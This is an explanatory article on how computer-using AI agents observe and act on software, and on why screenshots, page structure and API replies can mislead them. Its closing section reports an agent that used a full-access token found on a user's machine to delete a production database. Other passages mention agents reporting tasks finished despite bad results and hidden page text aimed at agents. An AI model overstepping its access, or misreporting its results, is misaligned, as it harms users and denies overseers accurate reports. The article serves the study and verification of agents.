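# When an AI agent's view of a computer differs from the state its actions change

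## How an agent observes and changes a computer

A computer-using agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in ordinary software, such as filling in forms, editing files, sending messages and buying things. Its language model receives a description of the computer, often a screenshot or a text outline of a web page, and replies with an instruction, such as a mouse click, which a separate program carries out. The files, records, settings and live page contents that these instructions change make up the underlying state. The agent learns about this state only through an observation channel, which may be a screenshot, a page structure, a tool's reply or a summary. Any of these can be incomplete, out of date or wrong while the agent continues to act.

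Suppose someone asks an agent to order two desk lamps from a web shop if the total is below 60 dollars. The lamps cost 24 dollars each. Standard delivery adds 5 dollars, for a total of 53, and express adds 15, for a total of 63. The order page has a quantity field that starts at 1, a choice of delivery, a total, and a "Place order" button.

### One turn of the loop

The program that drives the browser, which developers often call the executor, captures an observation of the order page and sends it to the model with the task. The model picks an action, such as clicking the quantity field. The executor performs the click on the live page and captures a new observation to begin the next turn. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for a product that lets Claude models operate a desktop, describes the same cycle and notes that the developer's application runs every action.

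Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, a study of browser agents on changing web pages, write the loop down compactly. At step $t$ the environment has an underlying state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation

$$o_t = O(s_t),$$

where $O$ is the function that turns states into observations. Given $o_t$ and the goal, the agent selects an action $a_t$, and applying that action yields the next state $s_{t+1}$. Each action also has a target binding, $\mathsf{Bind}(a, s)$, meaning the concrete element or value that $a$ refers to in state $s$.

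*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark that poses the same web tasks on six versions of each site, uses nearly the same formalism and adds a transition function, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, which is treated as deterministic. That suits a test shop running in a container, but timers, scripts and other customers also change a live shop, so its $s_{t+1}$ depends on more than the agent's action. Ishmam and Marino also point out that the model seldom receives the full history of a run. Agents usually get the latest observation plus their own earlier responses, so most of what an agent retains about a previous page is what it wrote about that page at the time.

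It is easy to confuse the observation $o$ with the state $s$. Google's *Computer use*, the guide to the equivalent tool for Gemini models, titles the last of the loop's four steps "Capture the new environment state", but the application captures a screenshot at that step, which is $o_{t+1}$. In Google's sample code, the application waits up to five seconds for the page to load, then pauses for one more second before returning a result. If the shop handles the order in a background request that takes longer than the pause, the screenshot can still show an unsent form after the order exists.

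Claude can return a short batch of actions in one turn (click, type, take a screenshot), and the executor runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Only the screenshot has to come back as an image. For the click, Anthropic accepts a reply of "OK", which confirms that the executor sent the click but doesn't show what the shop did with it. In its guide to computer use, OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write scripts, which can combine actions, loops and conditions in one call. Such a script can change the state many times between observations.

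### The layers behind the order page

The shop's server keeps the lasting record of the cart, prices and orders. The browser uses what the server last sent to build the document object model (DOM), a live tree of the page's elements, text and attributes. Scripts may have changed the DOM since then. Form fields hold values that someone has typed but not yet sent. The browser draws the part of the page that fits in the window as pixels on the screen.

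People tend to forget the layer of unsent values, partly because HTML keeps them apart from the page's code. According to *The input element*, a chapter of the WHATWG standard that browsers implement, the `value` attribute in the code gives only a field's default value. When a user changes the field, the browser sets a "dirty value flag", and later changes to the attribute no longer alter what the field holds. web.dev's tutorial *Form attributes in depth* gives the example of a name field. A script that reads the field's `value` property gets the current text, while a script that calls `getAttribute('value')` gets the initial text, however much the user has typed. The field's value can even differ from what the user typed, as in the example in WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure* of somebody who enters the word "three" into a numeric field.

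For the lamps, on a simple shop that sends the form only when the buyer presses the button, the layers might run like this:

| Moment | Quantity on screen | `value` attribute | Field's current value | Server's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page has loaded | 1 | 1 | 1 | cart with 1 lamp |
| The agent has typed 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | cart with 1 lamp |
| The agent has clicked "Place order", and the shop has saved the order but not refreshed the page | 2 | 1 | 2 | order for 2 lamps |
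| The agent has clicked "Place order", and the request has failed without an error message | 2 | 1 | 2 | cart with 1 lamp |

The last three rows can produce the same screenshot. In the notation above, they are different states $s$ with the same $O(s)$, so even a model that reads the screenshot perfectly could not tell them apart. Reading the DOM would not help, because the rows match in the DOM columns too. The agent needs either a later observation, after the page has updated, or a way to read the server's record.

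### One button in four forms

In a screenshot 1440 pixels wide and 900 high, the "Place order" button might be a coloured rectangle centred at (980, 630). The model has to infer from its appearance that it is a button, because nothing in the image labels it as one. To press it, Claude returns a `left_click` with the coordinate `[980, 630]`. Gemini models give click coordinates on a 1000 by 1000 grid, which the application scales to the real screen, so the same click has x = 681 and y = 700. Gemini's click also includes an `intent` field, in which the model gives a reason for the action.

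In the DOM, the button is an element with a name and a place in a form:

```html
<form action="/orders" method="post">
  <label for="qty">Quantity</label>
  <input id="qty" name="qty" type="number" value="1">
  <button id="place-order" type="submit">Place order</button>
</form>
```

An agent that received this fragment after typing 2 would still find `value="1"` in it.

Browsers derive a slimmer structure from the DOM for screen readers and similar aids. This is the accessibility tree. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry in a widely used web reference, lists four properties for each object in it: a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state, such as checked or unchecked. Playwright's *Snapshots* documents a server that hands this tree to language models as text, and there the button would be a single line:

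```text
- button "Place order" [ref=e12]
```

The agent presses the button by sending back its reference, `e12`. The reference is valid until the page changes. If the agent uses it after that, the tool returns an error message that suggests taking a new snapshot.

Through an API, a programming interface that a shop offers to other software, there is no button at all. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* sets out how ChatGPT can order from a merchant's server by exchanging structured requests and replies. It belongs to the Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page's subject, an open standard that Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created for purchases by agents. Cut down to essentials, the lamp order would look like this:

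```text
POST /checkout_sessions                 {"items": [{"id": "lamp", "quantity": 2}]}
POST /checkout_sessions/{id}            {"fulfillment_option_id": "standard"}
POST /checkout_sessions/{id}/complete   {"payment_data": {...}}
GET  /checkout_sessions/{id}
```

The replies to the first two requests list the items, the delivery options and the totals. In the specification's sample data, switching from standard to express delivery raises the total from 430 to 830. The reply includes the new total, so a program can compare it with a limit. The `complete` request replaces the button click and is the commit, the action that makes a lasting change. The final `GET` fetches the session again, so that the agent or anyone else with access can see what the merchant's server now holds. A reply can still contain errors. The specification's first sample gives the tax as 30 in the line item and as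 "0.30" in the list of totals.

### Kinds of agent

How an agent observes and how it acts are separate choices. Jiang and colleagues classify browser agents by both: an agent may observe structured text, screenshots or both, and it may act on named elements, at screen coordinates, or through scripts and API calls. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that spans desktop, mobile and web software, also specifies an observation mode and an action mode for each run. An agent can even click at coordinates on a page without receiving a picture of it, because Playwright can print each element's position and size beside its line in the tree.

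A pixel-based agent observes screenshots and acts with a mouse and keyboard, using screen coordinates. Anthropic's and Google's computer use tools and the `computer` tool in OpenAI's guide all work this way. The approach is appealing because it works across a wide range of software. Shen and colleagues chose screenshots as their main setting because every platform they test can supply them, whereas accessibility data is incomplete or missing in some applications. Anthropic's product announcement *Build production agents with computer use* makes a similar case for applications not designed for automation.

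A DOM-based agent observes the DOM or the accessibility tree and acts on named elements. Playwright's server does this by default. OpenAI's guide describes a similar browser toolset, and in its example the model receives the page's text and a list of controls, each with a reference, a role and a label. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study that identifies agents from the traces they leave on a website, separates DOM readers from accessibility-tree readers. It classes the open-source framework Browser Use as a DOM reader and the WebSurfer component of AutoGen, another open-source framework, as an accessibility-tree reader. The two classes differ in what they can read, but "DOM-based" covers both here because both press a button by its identity.

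An API-based agent reads and changes state through programming interfaces, tools or shell commands. ChatGPT acts as one when it calls a merchant's checkout server, but in that design a person clicks "Buy" before ChatGPT sends the `complete` request.

Many current products are hybrids. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude both the accessibility tree and screenshots, and its `left_click` accepts either an element reference or a coordinate. Anthropic recommends references where the page has a usable tree, because a reference still identifies the right element after a layout shift that would make a coordinate wrong. Coordinates are the fallback for content that the tree does not describe, such as embedded video, remote-desktop windows and interfaces drawn on a canvas. Playwright's *Vision Mode* adds coordinate clicks to a tree-reading agent for much the same reason. Kang and colleagues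 classify a hybrid by its main way of reading the page, which is a workable rule, although a single run can switch channels from step to step.

An agent that writes code can be pixel-based or API-based, depending on what the code does. In OpenAI's desktop example, the model writes Python that takes screenshots and moves the mouse with PyAutoGUI, a library for simulating input, so the agent is pixel-based. If the same model wrote a script that sent the four checkout requests above, it would be API-based.

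### Overseeing and verifying

Two questions apply to every channel: whether the agent is overseeable and whether it is verifiable. An agent is overseeable if a person or monitoring program can correctly understand its pending and past actions in time to intervene. It is verifiable if someone can check its results against the underlying state without relying on the agent's account.

A person or program checking an agent's work can observe the computer through a different channel from the agent's. In a small exercise in OpenAI's guide, a model works only from screenshots to open the details of a fictional parcel, while the surrounding program checks its work using the page's structure. Before each click, the program looks up where the permitted control is on the live page and allows the click only if the coordinates fall inside it. It repeats this test at the moment of clicking, in case the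 page has moved since the approval. When the run ends, the program reads from the DOM whether the details section is open and raises an error if it is closed, regardless of what the model reported.

A careful look at the DOM is enough for the parcel page, because the open section is the result. The result of the lamp order is stored on the shop's server, so the same check could miss it. Shen and colleagues designed their scoring around this problem, and they mention shopping tasks that appear complete while the cart record is inconsistent. They score a run $\tau$ as $R(\tau) = g(s_T)$, where $s_T$ is the final state and $g$ is a program written to inspect it for that task. The formula does not include the agent's observations or its closing message.

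An agent's actions can be easy to watch even when their result is hard to check independently, and the reverse is also possible. A person may be able to follow every click a pixel-based agent makes in an old insurance portal, but have no way to read the saved claim except through the same screen. An API-based agent can send an order for a lamp before anyone has time to read the request, but leave a record that any authorised program can fetch.

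## What each channel leaves out

An agent working in an old insurance portal can see only the portal's screen. In *StateAct*, a Salesforce paper about an agent that works mainly through code, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) argue that no improvement in vision can make screenshots sufficient in general. With small changes, their argument also applies to the other observation channels.

### Different states, same picture

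For a screenshot, write $f_{\text{render}}$ in place of the general observation function $O$:

$$o_{\text{pix}} = f_{\text{render}}(s).$$

Different states can produce the same pixels. The lamp page, for example, could look the same whether or not the shop had saved the order. Even a better vision model therefore can't always determine the state from the pixels alone.

The second premise is that success is a property of the state. Someone who asks for a finished spreadsheet wants the file itself rather than a picture of it. Let $G(s)$ be 1 if the task has succeeded in state $s$ and 0 otherwise.

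Now take two states $s$ and $s'$ that look the same, with $G(s) = 1$ and $G(s') = 0$. Anyone who judges success from the screenshot applies some rule $\tilde{G}$ to the pixels, and

$$\tilde{G}(f_{\text{render}}(s)) = \tilde{G}(f_{\text{render}}(s')),$$

so the rule gives both states the same verdict and gets one of them wrong.

This conclusion requires two states that look alike but differ in whether the task succeeded. Two copies of a file with different modification dates may look identical on screen, but for most tasks either copy would do. Yang and colleagues therefore limit the claim to tasks whose result depends on content the screen does not show.

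Their example is a spreadsheet in which cell B7 displays 1,240. Suppose the five cells above it add up to 1,240, and the user asked for a total that stays correct when the figures change. The agent may have entered a formula, or it may have typed the number:

| | B7 contains `=SUM(B2:B6)` | B7 contains 1240 |
|---|---|---|
| The screen when the agent finishes | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| The screen after someone raises B4 by 100 | 1,340 | 1,240 |
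| Did the agent do what the user asked? | yes | no |

A final screenshot shows only the first row. A few lines of code can read the cell from the saved workbook and return its formula or number.

Much of what a screenshot omits is routine application state. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand changes on a desktop, lists keyboard focus, the current selection, the clipboard and unsaved edits as hidden state. A saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar.

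In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) constructed 800 pairs of histories in real Android apps. Both histories in a pair lead to the same screen and the same next action, but the action has different results. For instance, the current screen may not show that a file has been moved, even though the move determines what the next folder will contain. Other pairs differ in clipboard contents, list order or timer state. Liu and colleagues tested world models, which predict the next screen from the current screen and an action. They compared hashes of the complete input to confirm that each model received the same data for both histories in a pair.

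A model with the same input must make the same prediction $q$ for both histories. If the true outcomes follow distributions $P_A$ and $P_B$, and the histories occur with probabilities $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, the smallest average excess loss it can achieve is

$$\min_q \left[\pi_A D_{\text{KL}}(P_A \,\|\, q) + \pi_B D_{\text{KL}}(P_B \,\|\, q)\right] = \mathrm{JS}_\pi(P_A, P_B),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far a prediction is from the truth and $\mathrm{JS}_\pi$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is above zero whenever the outcomes differ. For two equally likely histories whose outcomes never overlap, it equals one bit, so the best possible prediction is a coin toss. More training data can't reduce that loss. The 800 pairs establish that the problem occurs in ordinary apps, though not how often, because Liu and colleagues built them to exhibit it.

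### Looking again

Yang and colleagues concede that an agent can take more than one screenshot. It can click on B7 and read the formula bar, scroll to the hidden rows, or open the shop's order history. Two states remain indistinguishable only if they look the same in every view, and for B7 one click is enough to tell them apart. Their argument therefore shows the limit of a given set of screenshots, but not that a pixel-based agent can never find out what a file contains.

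Looking again has drawbacks, however. An agent that checks 500 formulas by clicking needs hundreds of clicks, where a script needs one loop. The clicks also act on the live application, so opening an unread message can mark it as read, and a stray keystroke can overwrite the selected cell. Because the agent captures each view at a different moment, the views together may describe a state that never existed. Most importantly, the agent has to suspect that something is missing, and a cell showing the right number gives it no reason to click. Yang and colleagues add that small misreadings accumulate over hundreds of steps, which fits their finding that their agent's advantage over a screenshot-driven one almost disappears on short tasks.

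An agent can also keep a record of earlier screens. In Liu and colleagues' tests, giving models the interaction history helped only partly. Even when the outcome of an operation was explicit in the history, a model could assign its effect to the wrong object. A history also omits whatever other people or programs did out of the agent's sight.

Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, states the limit for a single screenshot as a proposition. The paper evaluates a checking program for agents, and its author founded the company that develops the program. Let $Y$ be 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise, let $O_{\text{px}}$ be one screenshot of the active pane, and let $S_{\text{pane}}$ be the visible state of that pane. Suppose the fact that decides $Y$ lies elsewhere, for example in an unopened tab or a closed mail folder. Then

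$$I(Y; O_{\text{px}} \mid S_{\text{pane}}) = 0,$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information: given the visible state, the pixels carry no further information about the outcome. For any checker $f$ that uses only the screenshot, it follows that

$$\Pr(f = \text{PASS}, Y = 0 \mid S_{\text{pane}}) = \Pr(f = \text{PASS} \mid S_{\text{pane}})\,\Pr(Y = 0 \mid S_{\text{pane}}).$$

If successful and failed runs can end on the same screen, a checker that uses only that screen can't tell them apart. It will either pass some failures or reject every run that ends there. To avoid both errors, it needs another source, such as a log or the reopened record.

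A screen can still be good evidence under this proposition. If 98 of every 100 "Order placed" screens in a shop belong to real orders, a checker that accepts them all will be wrong twice in a hundred. The proposition rules out only a checker that can pick out the two bad cases from the screen alone. The proof is brief because this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the deciding fact is off-screen.

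In Abrich's desktop tests, a small vision model judging from one frame did hardly better than chance. A version trained to compare the first and last frames did much better, so weak vision explains part of the problem. Abrich attributes about 45% of the silent errors, meaning runs that the agent reported as finished despite a bad result, to files, mail folders and settings that were not visible on screen.

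### Unnamed buttons and empty canvases

An accessibility tree is only as informative as the names that developers put into it. If a shop's cart has a heart icon for saving an item and a bin icon for removing it, and neither has a name, an agent may receive this:

```text
- button [ref=e12]
- button [ref=e13]
```

Both controls are present, and the agent can press either, but only the picture shows which one deletes the lamps.

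WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, runs an automated check on the home pages of the top million websites every year. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) gives an average of 6.9 form inputs per page in the February 2026 scan, a third of them without a proper label. Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* lists the errors by type: 53.1% of pages had images without alternative text, about 51% had unlabelled inputs, 46.3% had links with no text and 30.6% had buttons with no text.

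The survey's best-known number is a poor guide to what agents miss. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports an average of 56.1 errors per page, but according to Wissiak, about 34 of these are low-contrast text, which makes the pixels harder to read and leaves the accessibility tree unchanged. The more specific figures are probably too low for the pages they cover. The HTTP Archive cites a comparison in which every automated tool found less than half of the accessibility errors. The survey's figures also describe home pages, and an order form behind a login may have more errors or fewer.

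Phone apps have similar gaps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined AndroidControl, a 2024 dataset used to train and test agents, which contains phone screens recorded while people carried out tasks. They counted an element as needing a description if it showed no text and was either an image or something a user could operate. Of these elements, 42.7% had no description. Among input controls, such as text fields and switches, the share was about 73%, or 69% if hint text counts as a name. These figures are upper bounds, because the accessibility tree doesn't distinguish decorative images from meaningful ones, and a screen reader can sometimes take a name from a nearby label.

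In the same study, the icons that people tapped while recording the tasks had descriptions 9 percentage points more often than the other icons on the screens they visited. A test based on such recordings may therefore expose agents to fewer unlabelled controls than they would encounter elsewhere, but the recordings alone can't show whether this inflates the agents' scores.

Some controls never appear in the accessibility tree. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of a company that operates a browser agent, reports that Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their interface on a canvas, which exposes no individual elements to the DOM or to accessibility software. A DOM-based agent therefore can't select cell B7 of such a spreadsheet as a node. *ScaleCUA* (2025), which presents a family of open computer-use models, reports that System Settings on macOS draws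 controls in layers that have no accessibility tree, and describes recovering them by running an image detector on screenshots. On Android, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat the contents of web views, which are web pages embedded in apps, as unavailable through the tree.

Information in the accessibility tree can be wrong. *Tactile* (2026), a system that gives agents access to accessibility data, must handle out-of-date entries, large containers that hold nothing useful, and listed actions that do not reliably work.

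### Present in the DOM, absent from view

The DOM contains more than the tree, but it doesn't show whether a person can see an element, which depends on style rules, the scroll position and what the browser draws on top. When a cookie notice covers the "Place order" button, the button's HTML doesn't change. Vardanyan describes agents clicking on background elements while a dialog is open, because the page structure they received did not reflect the stacking order. A program can query the browser for an element's position and what lies on top of it, but this is a separate step, and the result can change whenever the page does. A page's author can also exploit this difference by including text that agents read but people never see.

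Length is also a problem. In Vardanyan's example, one text field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) reports an average of 2,473 DOM nodes per page in a dataset from 137 real websites, while a task typically involved about six actions on a page. Tools therefore shorten the structure before the model receives it, and can remove something that matters later.

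Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 40 open-source agents in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*. Of these, 58% relied on screenshots alone, 15% on page or interface structure alone, and 27% on both. Among 335 confirmed failures, 88 arose when the agent's tools observed the interface or located a target in it. Screenshot-only agents failed more often in observing the screen and carrying out actions. Structure-only agents failed more often in planning, where they mistook a DOM snapshot for evidence of progress. The researchers started from bug reports and then looked for the same faults in the other agents, so the counts show which kinds of failure occur, not how often an ordinary run fails.

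### The duplicate records

An experiment in *Screenshots Are Not State* shows how much a cut-down view can matter, although the paper's author first drew a different conclusion from it. An agent had to enter records in a web application. After the agent saved the first record, the test program killed its process and started a new one with no memory of the earlier work. The restarted agent was supposed to finish the job without saving the first record again.

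In the original version, the agent received at most 55 of the page's form controls and links, and none of the page's text. It had a log of its actions but no memory of what it had seen. Duplicate records appeared in 10 of 16 runs with one model and 11 of 16 with an older model. There were none when Abrich's program supervised the agent, which looked like strong evidence for the program. Telling the unsupervised agent to search for each record's reference code before creating it reduced the duplicates to 5 of 16 runs for each model, but mostly because runs lost records or didn't finish instead.

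Abrich then recognised that an agent without the page text often had no way to see the record it had saved. For the rerun, every agent received the page's controls, address, title and visible text. Each also had a notes field that carried over between steps, but the crash erased the notes. The rerun used the newer model on the 16 original tasks and 16 new ones. The unsupervised agent, the agent with the search instruction and the agent under supervision each produced 0 duplicates in 32 runs, and Abrich withdrew the original claim.

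Page text is the most likely explanation for the absence of duplicates. In all 32 unsupervised runs, the saved record appeared in the text before the restarted agent saved anything else. It was on the first page the agent received in 20 runs, and appeared after the agent opened a list or search page in the other 12. The restarted agent could not have learned of the first save from its notes. Still, six inputs changed at once between the two versions, including the number of steps allowed, and Abrich says the data cannot show which of them closed the gap. Zero duplicates in 32 runs is also compatible with a true duplicate rate of up to about 9%.

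The tasks favoured an agent that can read page text, because each record had a unique reference code, the crash came just after a confirmed save, and the application listed saved records as plain text. The rerun did not test three situations in which page text would not help: a save that takes effect only after the agent has read the page, a second worker handling the same job, and a record that never appears in any list or search result.

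### Fields that an API does not return

An API-based agent doesn't have to interpret a picture or a page, but it receives only the fields that the API's designer chose to return. For example, the lamp shop's web page may have a banner warning that express delivery is suspended this week. If the checkout reply has no field for such notices, the agent may choose express delivery. Two states that differ only in the banner produce identical replies, so the screenshot argument applies here too, with the API's reply $g(s)$ in place of $f_{\text{render}}(s)$.

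Yang and colleagues call direct access to program state "effectively invertible" over the part of the state that a task touches. That is true of B7 once the workbook is on disk and the agent has found it, but less so while someone has the workbook open, because a script that reads the file gets the last saved version and misses any unsaved edits. Reading the formula also doesn't by itself give the figure that the user sees. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some applications have no comprehensive API. A stripped-down version of their agent with only a command line earned less partial credit than an agent working from screenshots.

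### When the picture is the result

Yang and colleagues name image editing, page layout and the look of a chart as tasks where the user asked for a particular appearance. Success in these tasks depends on the rendered output, so the information that rendering discards does not matter. For example, when an agent adds a chart to a report, the file may contain the right numbers, title and axis labels, and a program that checks each of them will find nothing wrong. If the labels overlap too badly to read, the problem is visible in the rendered chart.

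*StatePortal* (2026), a study of testing interactive software, argues that automated scoring that checks only program state can miss failures that appear only in the rendered output. It cites OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents, as evidence.

A program can render the saved file and show the result to a person or a model, instead of showing them a screenshot of the agent's desktop. Yang and colleagues' agent has a tool for viewing image files. Rendering the saved file is often better because a screenshot of the editing window may show changes that the agent has not yet saved. If someone asks an agent to crop a photograph, a checker has to look at the picture to judge the crop, and has to open the saved file to confirm that the crop was saved.

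## How an action can reach the wrong target

An agent can have all the information it needs and still change the wrong thing. To order the lamps, it has to pick out the "Place order" button, which it may do with a coordinate, a reference such as `e12`, or a request to the shop's server. The target binding of action $a$ in state $s$, written $\mathsf{Bind}(a, s)$, is whatever $a$ refers to in that state.

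Let $e^*$ stand for the element or record that the agent means to act on. There are three possible outcomes:

- $\mathsf{Bind}(a, s) = e^*$, and the action reaches its target.
- $\mathsf{Bind}(a, s)$ is undefined because the reference leads nowhere. The call fails and the agent receives an error, so the mistake is loud.
- $\mathsf{Bind}(a, s) = e'$, where $e' \neq e^*$. The action reaches something else and no error appears, so the mistake is silent.

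All three can occur on a page where nothing moves, although a page that changes during the agent's delay adds further ways to miss.

### Four ways to refer to a target

| Way of referring | Example | What it refers to | How it goes wrong on a still page | Loud or silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | click at (980, 630) | whatever is on top at that point | the model misjudges the position, or a program scales it wrongly | silent |
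| Element reference | press `e12` | the element that the tool labelled `e12` | the model chooses the label of a similar control | silent, but loud if no element has that label |
| Selector | press `button.apply` | any element that fits the description | several elements fit | depends on the tool |
| Record identifier | delete volume `3d2c42fb-...` | one record on a server | the identifier belongs to a different record | silent, but loud if no such record exists or the agent lacks permission |

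A selector is a pattern that describes elements, such as "a button with the class `apply`". If three buttons match, the browser's `querySelector` function returns the first one without any warning, whereas Playwright by default raises an error when an action's selector matches more than one element.

A wrong reference is more likely to reach a real target, instead of causing an error, when more of the possible references are valid. Every point on a screen has something under it, even if it's only the page background, so a wrong coordinate almost never produces an error. A long random identifier with one wrong character almost certainly matches no record, so the server will reject it. But if a shop numbers its orders 1042, 1043 and so on, one wrong digit leads to another customer's order.

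A guessed file name can either fail or match the wrong file. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of desktop tasks in which agents can use both the screen and software tools, describes an agent that had to convert a picture of a receipt to PDF. The agent guessed that the file was called `receipt.jpg`, and the tool returned an error because no such file existed. The agent then listed the folder, found `OIP.jpg` and converted that. If an old `receipt.jpg` had been in the folder, the first call would have converted the wrong receipt.

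### Misjudged positions

A pixel-based agent has to turn "the 'Place order' button" into screen coordinates, a step that researchers call grounding. If the button is 120 pixels wide and 40 high, a click aimed at its centre still hits it when off by less than 60 pixels horizontally and less than 20 vertically. Toolbar icons leave much less room for error. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues) tests grounding on high-resolution screens of professional software, where targets are especially small.

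Scores on this test have risen quickly. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the security of screen-reading agents, quotes 18.9% for one specialised model and 43.6% for the best one it lists. It concludes that better models are unlikely to remove the problem. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, announcing a model released in September 2026, gives 92.7% for that model, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all without tools.

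The remaining errors still add up. If errors were independent, a model with 92.7% accuracy per target would hit ten equally difficult targets in a row about 47% of the time. This underestimates success in everyday work, because most web pages have larger buttons and an agent can often notice a miss and try again. But trying again doesn't help if the stray click has already sent or deleted something.

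Liu and colleagues also state that 56.7% of agents' actions miss their intended target, and they attribute the figure to *OSWorld-MCP*. But *OSWorld-MCP* reports no rate of missed clicks. In its tests, Claude 4 Sonnet, the best single model, completed 43.3% of the tasks when it had both the screen and tools, so 56.7% is probably the share of tasks that it failed. An agent can fail a task by following a bad plan or running out of steps, even if every click hits its target, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often clicks miss.

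### Coordinates from a resized screenshot

A model can point to exactly the right spot in its picture and still miss on the screen, if the two have different sizes. Suppose the executor shrinks the 1440 by 900 screenshot of the order page to 1152 by 720 before sending it. The centre of the "Place order" button moves from (980, 630) to (784, 504), and the executor has to scale the model's answer back:

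$$x_{\text{screen}} = x_{\text{image}} \cdot \frac{1440}{1152}, \qquad y_{\text{screen}} = y_{\text{image}} \cdot \frac{900}{720}.$$

If the developer forgets this step, the click lands 196 pixels too far left and 126 too high. The error shrinks towards the top-left corner, so a click meant for (40, 20) is off by only 8 pixels horizontally and 4 vertically. A developer who tests the agent on a menu in that corner may conclude that everything works.

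Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* describes two ways an action can reach the wrong target by accident. Macs often capture screenshots at twice the resolution of the coordinates used for clicks. For Claude's 4.6 generation, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels or more exceeds the size limit, so Anthropic's service shrinks it without warning.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes openJiuwen, a Huawei project that builds the software around an agent's model. The paper calls the scaling error "systematic and silent". The project's program captures the target window at its native resolution, and the model gives coordinates in the pixels of that capture. The program then adds the window's position on the screen to those coordinates, so the model doesn't have to rescale them.

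### Keystrokes and focus

A typing action usually includes no coordinates. The operating system sends each keystroke to whichever window and field has the keyboard focus, so "type 2" binds to the focused field even if the agent intended another. On the order page, a click just beside the quantity field may leave the focus in the shop's search box. The agent then types 2 there, and the order stays at one lamp. The damage can be greater with two windows side by side. For example, pressing Delete to remove a word in a draft may instead remove the selected message in the mail program.

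In Yu and colleagues' design, an input action can name its target window. The program then sends the input only if it can bring that window to the front. Otherwise it sends nothing and reports a failure, so the mistake does not go unnoticed. The program does not check which field inside the window will receive the input, so it would not catch the 2 in the search box. Input that names no window is not checked at all.

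It is unclear how many tasks would fail without these precautions. The full agent solved all 49 test tasks in a word processor and an image editor, while a version without several checks on its actions solved 47. Yu and colleagues do not trace either failure to a missing check, and each version ran only once. The weaker version also kept much of the protection against wrong targets, because it still aimed in native pixels and raised the target window before sending input.

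### The right control in the wrong table

An agent that uses element references can still choose the wrong element, even though it doesn't have to judge positions. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,910 short tasks with common web controls. One page has three small tables that look alike, named Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros and press that table's "Apply" button. If it filters Orders instead, it gets no error message, and the screen still shows a filtered table.

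A shortened list of the page's controls could make the choice harder still:

```text
- button "Apply" [ref=e21]
- button "Apply" [ref=e34]
- button "Apply" [ref=e47]
```

Each reference leads to exactly one button, but without the table names the agent has to guess which one it needs.

Guan and colleagues sorted the failed runs by cause in two ways. A rule-based program attributed 11.2% of 8,864 failures by five models to missed or mistaken targets. A language model that read all 2,752 failed runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attributed 31.6% to the same category. The two samples differ, and the category combines clicks that missed a control with clicks on the wrong copy of it, so the share of failures caused only by clicking the wrong copy remains unknown.

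A moderate amount of clutter on the page lowered the success rate of agents that clicked at coordinates by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for agents that also received the accessibility tree and pressed elements by reference. These agents differed both in what they saw and in how they referred to targets. The Set-of-Marks method helps separate these effects. It draws a number on each control in the screenshot and lets the agent answer with that number. GPT-5 mini succeeded on 78.5% of tasks with numbers and 48.9% with coordinates, while GPT-5.4 succeeded on 77.0% with numbers and 83.8% with coordinates. Numbered controls can help a model that clicks inaccurately, but the numbers also cover parts of the screenshot, and a model that already clicks accurately may do better without them.

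### A valid call on the wrong database

An API call can name its target exactly, but the agent may be wrong about what the name refers to. This happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent made a single API call to the hosting company, Railway, that deleted the production database, which customers relied on.

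Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account and prints the request. Its central part is short:

```text
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The identifier was valid, and Railway deleted the storage volume it referred to. This line doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production, so anyone who read the request before it was sent would have had to look up the identifier.

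The agent had authorised the call with a token (a kind of password for programs) that it found on the user's computer. This token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment. If the agent had used one limited to staging, the same request should have failed with an error.

Why the agent chose this volume is less certain. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that when founder Jer Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had assumed the wrong environment and acted on guesses. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to its action. Abdelwahab writes that the agent treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, which is compatible with the agent's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

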